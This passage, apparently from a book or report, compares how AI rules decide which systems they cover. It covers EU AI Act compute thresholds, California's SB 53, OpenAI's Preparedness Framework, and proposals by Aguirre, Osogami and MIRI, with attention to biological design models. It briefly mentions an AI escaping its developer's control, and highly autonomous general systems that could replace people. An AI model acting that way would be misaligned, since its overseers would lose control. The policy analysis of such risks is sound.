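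These duties protect people's jobs, health and rights, so they have little to do with the larger dilemma. The Act does not list protein or DNA design as a high-risk use, and it exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

For models, the Act relies on generality, defining a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This is close to what alignment theorists mean by general AI, but it requires much less generality and is just as hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a simpler criterion. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from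 text.

The Commission chose computation because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines the size of a model with the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with a billion parameters would reach 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which no other kind of output allows to the same extent.

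It admitted that computation is an imperfect measure of generality, and allowed exceptions in both directions. Its examples show how they work.

| What the model does | Training FLOP | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | 10²⁴ | Probably |
| Generates text but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | No, although it meets the criterion |
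| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No |

The transcription model meets the simple criterion because it produces text and has had plenty of training, but the European Commission would exclude it because it only does transcription well. The chess and weather models don't meet the criterion.

None of the examples is a biological model, but the same reasoning would probably exclude most biological models. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the formula gives roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twenty times the threshold. But DNA is not language in the Commission's sense. A regulator could still argue that predicting the effects of mutations and designing genomes are distinct tasks, since any measure of generality depends on how people count tasks. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's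 Court of Justice has the final say.

Specialising a general model can create another gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation to do so. Suppose a biology company takes a model that was trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further on biological data with 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about 3% of the original computation, so the company would normally have no such duties, even if the extra training made the model much more useful for designing germs.

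### When a general model becomes a systemic risk

All providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The July 2026 amendments did not change that threshold, as the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* confirms. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so the test considers agency to some extent. According to the AI Act Service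 Desk, autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents.

The comparison with the most advanced models makes the standard move. Suppose a model can give a terrorist real help in 2026, and by 2028 dozens of models are much more capable. The old model can still help the terrorist just as much, but its provider could argue that it no longer belongs among the most advanced. Helping with a weapon requires a fixed level of ability, and a ranking doesn't measure that. (The terrorist might prefer one of the newer models, of course, but their providers may have better safeguards.)

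A provider can't take a model out of the class by adding safeguards. The European Commission reasoned that a dangerous model with good protection still poses risks that somebody has to keep assessing. This is sensible because protection can fail. It also fits the distinction between a system's power and the limits placed on it, so a task AGI would remain in the class however tightly its builders restricted it.

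The threshold is outdated. Aguirre cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model like GPT-4 would still exceed the threshold, although the strongest models surpassed GPT-4 long ago. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to that.

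The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data.

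### A state law and a company's thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models designed for general use and trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes both misuse and loss of control. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident might involve a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control. But if someone used a narrow DNA model to cause the same deaths, the law wouldn't apply to that model's developer.

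The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tries to measure dangerous abilities directly. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give beginners meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without people. OpenAI promised safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical one.

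This comes much closer to the danger than counting operations, but it depends on good tests. A written exam can measure what a model knows about biology without showing whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent would help a beginner cause severe harm. Companies can also change their own frameworks, and OpenAI's framework does not bind a university that releases a design tool.

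### Rules built on the distinction itself

Some researchers want the rules to target powerful agents more directly. Aguirre proposes singling out AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He thinks systems with one or two of these properties can be very useful and remain under control, but systems with all three could replace people.

Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. More limited systems would qualify for a safe harbour from this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to leave out at least one of the properties. Aguirre would also set hard caps on computation and require safety guarantees for the most dangerous systems. Specialised systems, including biological models, would still get oversight in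 proportion to their risk.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a company is worth. Suppose an AI has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. A company that had to pay in full should treat this as an expected cost of $1 billion. But if the company is worth only $10 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected cost is $10 million, a hundred times less. If a catastrophe left nobody to sue, they would pay nothing. This is a good reason for Aguirre to want caps as well as liability.

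In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), IBM researcher Osogami concentrates on autonomy. Osogami thinks training computation is a poor guide to agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning for longer after training. Measuring the computation they use while running isn't enough either, because several people might run copies of the same agent, one run might reuse another's stored results, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

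He would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row by itself. He argues that people can check single actions fairly well but can't be sure that thousands or millions of optimised actions will be safe together. In the simplest version of his rule, regulators may allow sequences of *T* actions if they know that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk.

One more action rarely seems dangerous, but if each extension could add one in a million to the risk, a thousand extensions could add 0.1%. Regulators would therefore have to check longer sequences against experience rather than approve each one because it is only slightly longer than the last. This is slow for rare disasters, because regulators would need about three million runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk per run is below one in a million.

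Counting actions is also difficult. If an agent writes a program that sends 10,000 emails and runs it with a single command, a regulator could count one action or 10,000. Even a system that acts only once can do harm if people can't understand its answer, as when a planning oracle outputs a disastrous plan.

MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 is the strictest of these proposals. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The ban would apply whether or not a model is general or acts on its own, so narrow AI would be allowed only if its training run was small enough or it received an exception. An international body could approve exceptions in fields it considered safe, and the draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples.

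This is a reasonable choice for people who think that one mistake could be fatal, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge generality. The limit also catches some models almost by accident, such as Evo 2, which would exceed it by the estimate above even though the treaty is not mainly about germs. But it is risky to describe "medical technology" as a safe field, since biologists also use design models to develop medicines.

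The thresholds differ so much that a chatbot trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal under the treaty but not covered by the Californian law. In the EU, it would count as general-purpose but would not be presumed to pose a systemic risk.

### Where each test goes wrong

For every test in the table, an error means covering a system that is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe or omitting one that could.

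| Test | Wrongly covers | Wrongly omits |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | A model like GPT-4, now far behind the strongest | A successor to Evo 2 that could design viruses dangerous to people |
| Californian law | A mediocre chatbot whose developer wasted 10²⁶ operations on it | A more efficient chatbot with the abilities of a frontier model |
| OpenAI's "High" level in biology | A model that does well on biology tests but is no help in a laboratory | A tool that helps trained biologists make a known threat but is too hard for beginners |
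| Aguirre's three properties | A brilliant independent agent that is securely confined to proving the Riemann hypothesis | A protein-design model that can make toxins deadlier |
| Osogami's limit, in its simplest form | A greenhouse controller that adjusts the heating thousands of times | An oracle that gives one disastrous answer |
| MIRI's treaty | A very large weather model, unless it gets an exception | A small protein-design model that is useful to terrorists |

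Several of these rules include ways to correct mistakes. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a model like GPT-4, and Osogami would also allow a sequence of actions that closely resembles one with a good safety record, so the greenhouse should be allowed. Wrongly covering a system does little harm if its developer only has to write a report, or pays only when harm occurs, but the treaty's mistakes could deprive people of a better weather forecast.

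Biological models account for most of the serious omissions, and lowering the general thresholds wouldn't help much because some of these models are tiny. A rule could refer to biology directly, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did. The order, which President Trump repealed in January 2025, required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its threshold for other models. Such a rule would cover Evo 2, but it would also cover an equally large model of wheat genomes, and it would still miss the small biological models.

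Lawmakers can also regulate a narrow system by its purpose. The EU's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown. Regulators can apply this ban without deciding whether a system is general or an agent. Regulating by purpose is harder in biology, because design models are usually meant to find medicines, and people who misuse them won't disclose their own purpose. Checks on DNA orders avoid that problem because they apply to what people try to make, whichever model they used to design it.
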